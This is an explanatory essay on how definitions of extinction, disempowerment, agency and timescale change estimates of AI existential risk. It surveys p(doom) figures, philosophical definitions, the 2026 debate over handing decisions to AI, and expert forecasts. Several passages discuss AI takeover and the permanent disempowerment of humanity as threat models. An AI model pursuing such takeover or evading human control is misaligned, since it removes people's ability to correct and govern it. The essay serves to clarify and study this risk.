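# How definitions of harm, agency and timescale shape views on AI existential risk

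## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Human extinction is the clearest case, but people disagree about which other outcomes count. The heads of several leading AI companies and many of the field's best-known scientists have publicly treated the risk as serious, while other prominent researchers dismiss it. They disagree partly because they expect different things from the technology and partly because they use the terms differently. Two people can expect the same next fifty years and still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, because one is thinking of extinction and the other of humans losing control.

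### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early illustration of both. People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the machine's goal takes no account of people, without any malice or malfunction in the ordinary sense.

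In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from two other routes to disaster. These are misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm (such as by designing a pathogen), and systemic risk, where unintended harm builds up as AI spreads through the economy and politics. Grey and Segerie concede that most real cases would mix these causes.

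A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which humanity may recover. Forecasters often set the threshold at the death of 10% of people. Grey and Segerie use about the same share but count people affected, which is a much lower threshold. Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of real influence over its own future, which could happen even with everyone alive and well. Much of the dispute over definitions concerns this last possibility.

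### Why p(doom) figures mislead

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to disaster. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X. It implies that "doom" is a defined event, but people often state a P(doom) without defining it.

Suppose two people both give a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 50% chance that AI systems permanently take over the running of the world but people survive, and a 40% chance that people stay in charge. When asked for their p(doom), one answers 10% and the other 60%, because only the second counts a takeover that people survive as doom. No evidence about AI would settle this disagreement, since they already hold the same beliefs about AI.

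Conversely, a low p(doom) can hide a bleak forecast. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If someone uses "doom" only for the very worst outcomes, the other 80% may consist mostly of futures where humanity survives with drastically reduced prospects. The post recommends dropping the word "doom" and stating expectations about permanent disempowerment directly.

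The alignment researcher Paul Christiano quoted a few numbers on a podcast and saw people misread them. He responded in *My views on "doom"* (2023) by answering several versions of the question.

| What happens | Probability | How the figure breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% systems that humans build; 7% later systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through AI takeover; 9% through other causes, such as a more destructive war |
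| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% other extinction; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

"Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labor obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. Subtracting the 11% for deaths through takeover from the 22% for takeover leaves about 11 points for futures in which AI systems govern and most people live. Christiano's p(doom) is therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which row counts as doom. He warned against taking any of these figures too seriously, gave them "0.5 significant figures" and admitted that an answer of 50% might be 33% or 66% on another day. That variation is as large as the gap between the rows, but the 46% would remain the largest figure even if his estimates shifted, because it adds further outcomes to the takeover figure. One reader, whose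 own figure for the third row was 80–90%, replied that their views were closer than they had seemed, because the reader had assumed Christiano's number was nearer 20% than 50%.

Dates and conditions cause the same trouble. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the things people mean by p(doom): that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds either artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence. The last two are conditional probabilities, and the condition can change the figure a lot. A person who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and humanity a 20% chance of dying if it does, can honestly report 20% with the condition or 10% without it.

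Each version also has its own cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. For the version with a short deadline, the crux may be whether today's language models can become generally intelligent at all. The version that assumes superintelligence makes that question irrelevant, so the remaining crux is how hard such a system is to align. King wanted people to stop using the term altogether. That seems unlikely now, but the list is useful whenever a figure appears without a definition.

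### From a 2002 paper to the argument of 2026

The idea of existential risk covered more than extinction from the beginning. Bostrom, then at Oxford, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a world war with conventional weapons or a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks were those that affect all of humankind and either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

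AI appears in the paper under both headings. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth in a list of sudden extinctions that Bostrom ranked roughly by likelihood, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. "Flawed superintelligence" appears among futures in which an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a small part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. By the standards of the later debate, this was a loosely specified p(doom), because it covered every cause from asteroids to AI, combined extinction with survival in a stunted future, and had no date.

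Twenty-one years later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, released a prominent one-sentence warning about AI that narrowed the concern to extinction. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to its preamble, the statement was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and the organizers wanted to make known how many experts shared that concern.

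The short sentence names a definite outcome, extinction, but gives no date or probability, and "from AI" leaves the mechanism open. People with different views could therefore sign it, including someone afraid of terrorists with an AI-designed virus and someone afraid of a rogue superintelligence. In *Extinction from AI*, the campaign group ControlAI insists that extinction be taken literally, to mean that everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die. Philosophers who work on the concept of existential catastrophe find extinction too narrow for their purposes because, as Greaves puts it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, it does not cover all the cases of interest.

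Even the organizers used broader meanings alongside the narrow one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites, as a sign of public agreement, a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens "humanity's future", which a person can believe without expecting anyone to die. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, lists disempowerment and misinformation among the "immediate AI risks", separately from the threat to human existence. Under Bostrom's definition, however, disempowerment could itself be existential if it were permanent and drastic enough.

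For three more years this remained mostly an argument among specialists. It reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists that figure alongside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly", a different and probably much broader outcome. The article calls "doom" a catch-all. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, distinguished losing control from dying. He said that without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that if that happened, most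 people "could" die.

In November the dispute shifted from whether AI might kill people to whether it should govern them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control". Castro (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the topic. Nobody needs to die in the future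 these executives were arguing about, and people might even choose it. The 2023 sentence does not address whether such a future would be a disaster.

### Three questions and one example

Three questions run through these episodes, and people often answer them without noticing.

Extinction counts as harm on every account considered so far. People disagree about whether each of these also counts: mass death with survivors, a permanent dictatorship, and a pleasant life under machine rule.

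People disagree about whether AI is an agent. AI agency is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals over time with little human direction. On the tool view, AI does what people build and use it to do, so any danger comes from people. "Agency" can also refer to human agency, which is people's ability to steer their own lives and institutions. The fear was of AI agency when Axios wrote of "machines with agency" in September, and of a loss of human agency when Altman spoke of losing "agency" in November.

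Timescale can refer to when the harm occurs, how fast it happens or how long it lasts. A forecast for the next decade is a different claim from a forecast for all time. A takeover within a single week differs from a gradual loss of control over fifty years, though both may have the same outcome. A loss of control that people could reverse after a generation may not be existential.

An imaginary future helps distinguish the answers. By 2070, AI systems run the economy and government. Eight billion people live comfortably, but nobody can take back control by voting, striking or switching the systems off.

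This case is not an existential catastrophe if the term means extinction, and it is not a global catastrophe either, because nobody has died of it. It clearly is an existential catastrophe for Grey and Segerie, who count scenarios where advanced systems "permanently disempower humanity" as existential. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer is disputable. He included a stable world order like that of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which people live on but humanity's development stops for good. But his definition concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and AI systems might count as such life and go on to create an excellent future.

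Ordinary intuitions about disempowerment also vary. *Levels of Doom*, another forum post, places it "on the fence", since some people take it to imply extinction and others imagine a good place to live, partly because many already feel both powerless and fine.

The other two questions can change how people describe this world even if everyone's life in it stays the same. If the AI systems only carry out the orders of a few owners, someone who holds the tool view will call the result a seizure of power by people. A forecaster whose question closes in 2050 may record no disaster, even if the last chance to reverse course passed in 2045.

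## Which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe

Several standard definitions would let someone call the machine-run world of 2070 an existential catastrophe, even though nobody dies in it. This is because most of them follow Bostrom's 2002 paper in counting a drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Later authors have disagreed about what potential is, how certain its loss has to be, and whether people lose it when they lose control.

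### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

By 2013 Bostrom had revised the definition, adding the words "premature" and "desirable". In the wording that Greaves quotes, a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development" for good. Greaves explains that humanity is certain to die out eventually because the universe will become uninhabitable, so only an early extinction is a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Because of the word "desirable", a civilization that grows vast and powerful without containing anything worthwhile does not fulfill the potential in the definition.

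The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't list extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential. The destruction need not be total, as Ord includes a permanent collapse even if minor kinds of flourishing survive or a remote chance of recovery remains. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, proposes the wording "the vast majority" of potential to make explicit that some could remain. Under that definition, permanently losing a third of humanity's potential would not be an existential catastrophe, though it could still be among the worst things ever to happen.

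### Greaves's survey

Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, tests possible definitions by looking for counterexamples. She begins with the extinction of the human species and revises this to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. An oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

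The benchmark works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers dispute. Early extinction would be that bad on a totalist view, where the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. This is less clear if an outcome can be bad only when it is bad for someone, or if preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. Greaves assumes that extinction would be very bad and concedes that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark.

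Greaves next considers when to judge the event. One option is to judge it in hindsight, and to count it as an existential catastrophe if it did in fact make humanity lose a large fraction of its future value. Nobody could be sure at the time, because an AI-assisted takeover might look permanent and fall apart ten years later. This definition would also make helping a stranger across the road an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who met whom, and so which people were later born, and one of those people founded a permanent tyranny a century later. She finds this "arguably a little strange" but not fatal to the definition, since nobody could have seen it coming.

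The other option is to judge by expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event qualifies if the expected value it removes is more than some large fraction, α, of what humanity's immediate and painless extinction would remove:

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value given extinction)

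Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

One of her cases shows how the options differ. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology takes over the world, and there is only about a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. As an illustration, if a free future is worth 100, permanent life under the regime 5 and extinction 0, and a free future was certain before the takeover, then expected value falls from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. That 94% loss is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Under a definition that depends on what actually happens afterward, the takeover is only 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe.

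Greaves concludes that "lost potential", properly understood, is lost expected value. She uses the takeover case to reject defining potential as the best future that is still possible. Under that definition, the takeover has destroyed no potential, because a free future worth 100 remains possible. She also objects that hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Another proposal measures potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This leaves out much of what makes a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe, which is that nobody expects people to act that well under it.

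Expected value depends on which kind of probability is used. People's actual confidence is a poor guide, since a bad day can make someone gloomy about humanity's prospects without any catastrophe having occurred. Greaves compares two better candidates. Evidential probability is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. Objective chance is a feature of the world, like a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads.

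She tests them on a "secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over and a resistance movement remains hopeful. AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Say the public's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. With the scores above, expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.5. Then a leaked document proves that the regime is permanent, and expected value drops to 5. If an event counts as an existential catastrophe whenever learning of it lowers expected value this far, the leak is one. That seems wrong, because the leak only revealed a disaster that had already happened.

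Greaves proposes asking what the leak causes instead of what it reveals. This method is called counterfactual imaging, while the ordinary way of updating on news is called conditioning. Since a leak cannot make a regime permanent, imaging leaves the chance of permanence at 10% and expected value at 90.5. Using objective chances also gives the right answer, because the real chance of recovery was already tiny before the leak, but it requires specifying which science supplies the chances, such as physics, psychology or political science. Greaves finds this needlessly complicated and leans toward evidential probabilities with imaging. On this view, an unnoticed AI takeover would be a catastrophe from the moment it became irreversible, even if people believed for decades afterward that they could still take back control.

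She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She includes "permanent" to rule out enormous but brief suffering after which history returns to normal.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Instead of scoring futures, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three endpoints, any of which would be existential:

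- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, and with it most of humanity's long-term potential.
- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and has no realistic way to regain it.

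Sienicki and Sienicki define an endpoint by what actually happens in history. In their view, a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, just as a low chance of survival is not extinction. They would therefore not yet classify Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, whereas Greaves counts it as an existential catastrophe from the day of the takeover.

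They also point out that extinction takes the most evidence to establish. Human populations are widely scattered, and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Someone who shows that AI could wreck the world's institutions still has to explain what would kill everyone left.

The size of the risk depends on which outcomes are counted. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to extinction, 4% to irreversible collapse and 12% to permanent disempowerment. Counting only extinction gives a risk of 5%, while counting all three outcomes gives between 12% and 21%, depending on how much they overlap. The total is 12% if extinction and collapse occur only in futures that also contain disempowerment, and 21% if no two of the outcomes ever occur together. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.88, or about 20%, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying in this way because nothing guarantees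 independence. For example, a single AI takeover might first disempower people and then kill them.

A forecaster who considers only catastrophes can also miss part of the total risk. If a civilization-scale AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a 30% chance of leading to one of the endpoints if it does, it contributes 3% to the total. A further 8% chance that people slide into permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe would bring the total to 11%, most of it from futures without a visible disaster.

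### Four hard cases

Whether each of the four cases below counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. In the last case, humans have gone extinct and AI systems have taken their place.

| Case | Extinction of the species | Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Lost expected value (Greaves) | Three endpoints (Sienicki and Sienicki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand survivors | No | Only if they have almost no chance of recovery | Yes, if recovery is unlikely enough | Only if they can never rebuild |
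| World dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow | No | Yes for Ord, who allows a remote chance of recovery | Yes | Only if it proves permanent |
| Humanity lives well but never expands | No | Yes, if it could have achieved far more | Depends on how much value expansion would add | No, if people can still change course |
| Flourishing AI successors | Yes | No | No, if they can feel or create beings that can | Yes by default, but open to revision |

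A disaster that killed all but 8,000 of eight billion people would be the worst event in history by any ordinary standard. But if the survivors' descendants rebuilt over the next ten thousand years, most of humanity's potential might remain. On Greaves's approach, whether the disaster counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the survivors' chance of recovery at the time. If they have a 30% chance of full recovery, and their future is worth almost nothing otherwise, the expected loss is about 70% of humanity's potential. The disaster would then count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

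The dictatorship is clearly an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord if nearly everyone's prospects are gone for good. Whether it counts as disempowerment is less clear. If a dozen people run the regime, some humans still steer civilization, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence has to be spread among people before "humanity" has it.

Under some definitions, a humanity that never expands can count as an existential catastrophe. Ord holds that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, anything that locks in that state is an existential catastrophe, such as irrevocably abandoning new technology. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer now but may have lost most of what life could have offered. According to Convergence Analysis, Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes also includes "plateauing",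 where progress levels off far below what technology could achieve.

Whether this is persuasive depends on one's ethics. Suppose settling other planets would allow a thousand times as many good lives as staying on Earth. A totalist would say staying loses 99.9% of the future's value. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not how many there are, may see no loss.

Bostrom and Ord do not object to successors as such. Bostrom argues that the biological concept of a species does not match what we have reason to value, so our descendants could stop being *Homo sapiens* without any catastrophe. Another post for Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. His "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

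For Greaves, the successors must be intelligent and sentient (able to feel), or at least create beings that can feel. Ord agrees that feeling matters. His "desired dystopias", which are disasters that people choose, include people replacing themselves with machines that cannot feel. Whether AI successors would be a catastrophe may therefore depend on whether they are conscious, which nobody can currently test. These definitions also concern the long-run future, so they give almost no weight to the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, which most people would think of first.

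### If people live well, is losing control a harm?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people can have meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every piece of infrastructure, but they need institutions through which they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. Letting an app choose the route to work is not disempowerment, because it gives up none of this control. It is harder to say whether losing that control permanently would be a harm if life remained comfortable.

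One view is that human control matters in itself. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a vision common in San Francisco's AI circles, in which people become "the comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity would have consented to it, and concludes that this utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. Her objection applies even if the AI governs well. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries about people losing their agency, which he sees as part of what makes them human.

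If two worlds had equal health, wealth and happiness, but people governed themselves in only one, anyone who preferred the self-governing world would have to value self-government for something other than its effects on those three things. Similarly, many people would say that an adult whose guardian makes every important decision for life has lost something, even if the guardian is wise and kind and always chooses well.

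This alone does not show that the loss is an existential catastrophe. On Greaves's measure, if a free future scores 100, a person who scores comfortable machine rule at 90 sees a loss of 10%, which is regrettable but far below the threshold. A person who scores it at 30 sees a loss of 70%. If the threshold is 50%, the loss is an existential catastrophe only if self-government accounts for more than half the value of a free future, outweighing health, happiness and everything else that machine rule would preserve.

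The opposing view is that control matters only for its results. Mills reports that people who hold this view think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep control from AI once it is clearly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

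Even on this view, someone may have good reason to refuse the handover. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. Ord's desired dystopias include worlds that perpetuate a serious injustice forever because they never recognize it, whereas people who keep control can at least correct such a mistake later. Suppose that keeping control is worth 100, a permanent handover to a benevolent AI is worth 120, and a handover to a flawed one is worth nothing. The handover is then better only if the chance that the AI is benevolent exceeds 100/120, or about 83%. For someone who reasons this way, the decision depends on how well anyone can verify alignment. Someone who deducts 30 points for the loss of self-government would value a handover at only 90 even if the AI were certain to be benevolent, so no evidence about alignment would justify it.

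The LessWrong dispute over "low P(x-risk)" and "low P(doom)" was partly about whether such a loss counts as "existential". The title of the 2025 post alludes to the motte-and-bailey, a trick in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a bolder one. Here the modest claim is that AI will probably not kill everyone, and the bolder one is that existential catastrophe is unlikely.

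Critics of the broad definition argued from ordinary English, in which a war is existential for a country if it could destroy the country. A politician who called a war existential because it might slow future growth would seem dishonest. The critics thought that Bostrom had given one name to two different things, and that most people who now use the term do not mean what he meant. They also doubted that an AI that escaped control and took over most of the universe would leave people alive, so they thought survival under AI rule was too unlikely to matter much.

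Defenders of the broad definition replied that a superintelligence would give up very little by keeping humanity alive, but a great deal by letting people control a large share of the universe's resources. Survival with permanent disempowerment could then be quite likely. They added that the meaning of a word should not depend on the speaker's forecast, because people with different forecasts would then misunderstand one another. This point holds whichever forecast is right. The critics are also right that "existential" suggests death to most listeners, so anyone who uses it for disempowerment should say so.

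### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions

AI leaders argued about the same question in November 2026, but they were often talking about different kinds of handover. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her article also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI. In 2024 he had suggested that AI systems might come to lead research and direct human scientists, and had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which gives control some value apart from its results. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human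 control and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

In his reply, Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, lists his examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought giving AI more independence in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. According to Castro, he compared the question of AI governing to old arguments about autocracy, which might also make decisions more efficiently. An Axios spokesperson said the outlet stood by its reporting.

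Amodei's distinction fits the definition of disempowerment well at the extremes. A society that lets AI drive its cars can still change the traffic laws or ban the cars, but it loses that power if it irrevocably lets AI make its laws. Distributing an economy's resources is harder to classify, because an AI might do it as a task, yet whoever does it decides much of what people can have and do.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe how handing over many separate decisions can weaken the institutions through which people could take them back, even though each transfer might be reasonable. Some work has already been largely delegated. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might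 then keep the legal right to decide but be unable to use it sensibly.

Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without building anything different. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, reports his explanation that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not good. He developed the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he presented as his own view, not OpenAI's.

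Ball's point separates predicting a handover from approving of it, so someone can be sure that one is coming and still regard it as an existential catastrophe. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying.

Commentators disagreed about how to read Amodei. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the Axios framing uncharitable, because some decisions will obviously go to AI, and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

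Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that the leaders of all the companies, most of whom know that people do not want a handover, have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The only less bad alternative he knew of was not to build superintelligence. In a post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak had proposed using monitoring and aligned AI systems to keep people in control and dangerous AI in check. Mowshowitz praised the post but answered that this would at least require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak did not know how to impose. If Mowshowitz is right, rejecting a handover in principle does little to lower the chance of one.

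### The objection to "potential"

The philosopher Émile Torres and, separately, the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have objected that "potential" brings a contested ideal into a seemingly neutral definition. Only good futures count as potential, so someone has to decide which futures are good. The critics argue that the field has in practice assumed the ideal is a technologically advanced civilization with an enormous population spread across space. A commenter on a post for Convergence Analysis attacked the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" behind the most prominent idea of existential risk. If that ideal is wrong, or merely unpopular, researchers who call its loss an existential catastrophe are presenting the loss of what a minority hopes for as an emergency for everyone.

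Ord's definition does not strictly commit anyone to this ideal. Ord deliberately leaves open how possible futures determine humanity's potential, and the Convergence Analysis posts interpret that potential as the capacity to bring about whatever turns out to be valuable, including the welfare of other beings. Someone who thinks the best future is a small, peaceful one on Earth can therefore use the definition too. The drawback is that the definition does not determine whether a humanity that never expands has suffered a catastrophe.

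Greaves accepts that the concept of existential catastrophe involves values, since people discuss these events because they would be so bad. The main purely descriptive alternative is extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. She also points out that people with different ethics can agree on important cases. Even someone who doubts that extinction would be bad is likely to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

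More concrete definitions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Sienicki and Sienicki name survival, civilizational capacity and human influence instead of a single idea of potential, but acknowledge that someone still has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The objection is therefore strongest where the verdict depends on how large or advanced humanity might have become. Someone who wants a modest human population to live well on Earth forever can agree with Ord that a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, but reject his view that irrevocably giving up new technology would be one too.

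## How severe the harm must be, and whose harm counts

Most forecasts and laws about AI disasters set a threshold in deaths or dollars, usually far below an existential catastrophe, and don't mention humanity's potential. Experts can call a disaster more likely than not or very unlikely depending on where that threshold is set.

### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered disasters of two very different sizes.

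The smaller harm was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The larger harm was a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years. For this question the forecasters had to assume either slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

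| Median expert's chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 62% is unconditional, so it already takes into account how likely each speed of progress is, whereas each figure in the table assumes a particular speed. A consistent forecaster's unconditional figure for the larger catastrophe would average over all the speeds they think possible, so it would probably fall between their slow and rapid figures. If the typical expert's figure for 2050 is between 1% and 5%, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 10% of humanity makes the disaster somewhere between 12 and 62 times less likely. Moving from slow to rapid progress makes it only five times more likely, so the definition of the disaster matters more for these experts than how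 fast AI improves.

Forecasters also associated the two thresholds with different events. For the smaller disaster, they most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or to be involved in cyberattacks, followed by harm from military systems that use AI or act autonomously. Few such events would come close to killing 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings that would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed that many people. Someone who reasons this way can give the smaller disaster a high probability and the larger one a low probability without contradiction.

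### When "catastrophic" covers ten kinds of harm

A study led by researchers at MIT, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a much broader threshold and got much higher numbers. It collected answers from 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own in later rounds. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and rated the severity only of those they knew about.

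For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, has published the full scale. It describes each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
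| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

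If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest severity level that applied, so a harm could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The figure was 18% for concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

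Saeri and colleagues doubt that the thresholds within a level are equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. So if two experts both gave 15%, one might have been thinking of a worldwide dictatorship and the other of a very expensive computer failure. The top level also includes both a million deaths and human extinction, so we can't tell from the results how much of any figure is existential risk.

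The financial threshold may be especially easy to cross. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The new threshold may still be low if experts add up losses over all five years. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 and $35 billion for 2028, even if AI progress is slow. If annual losses never fall, they would total at least $155 billion from 2026 to 2030. Only part of this would be due to AI, but with losses this large, a catastrophe as the study defines it could consist largely of ordinary fraud.

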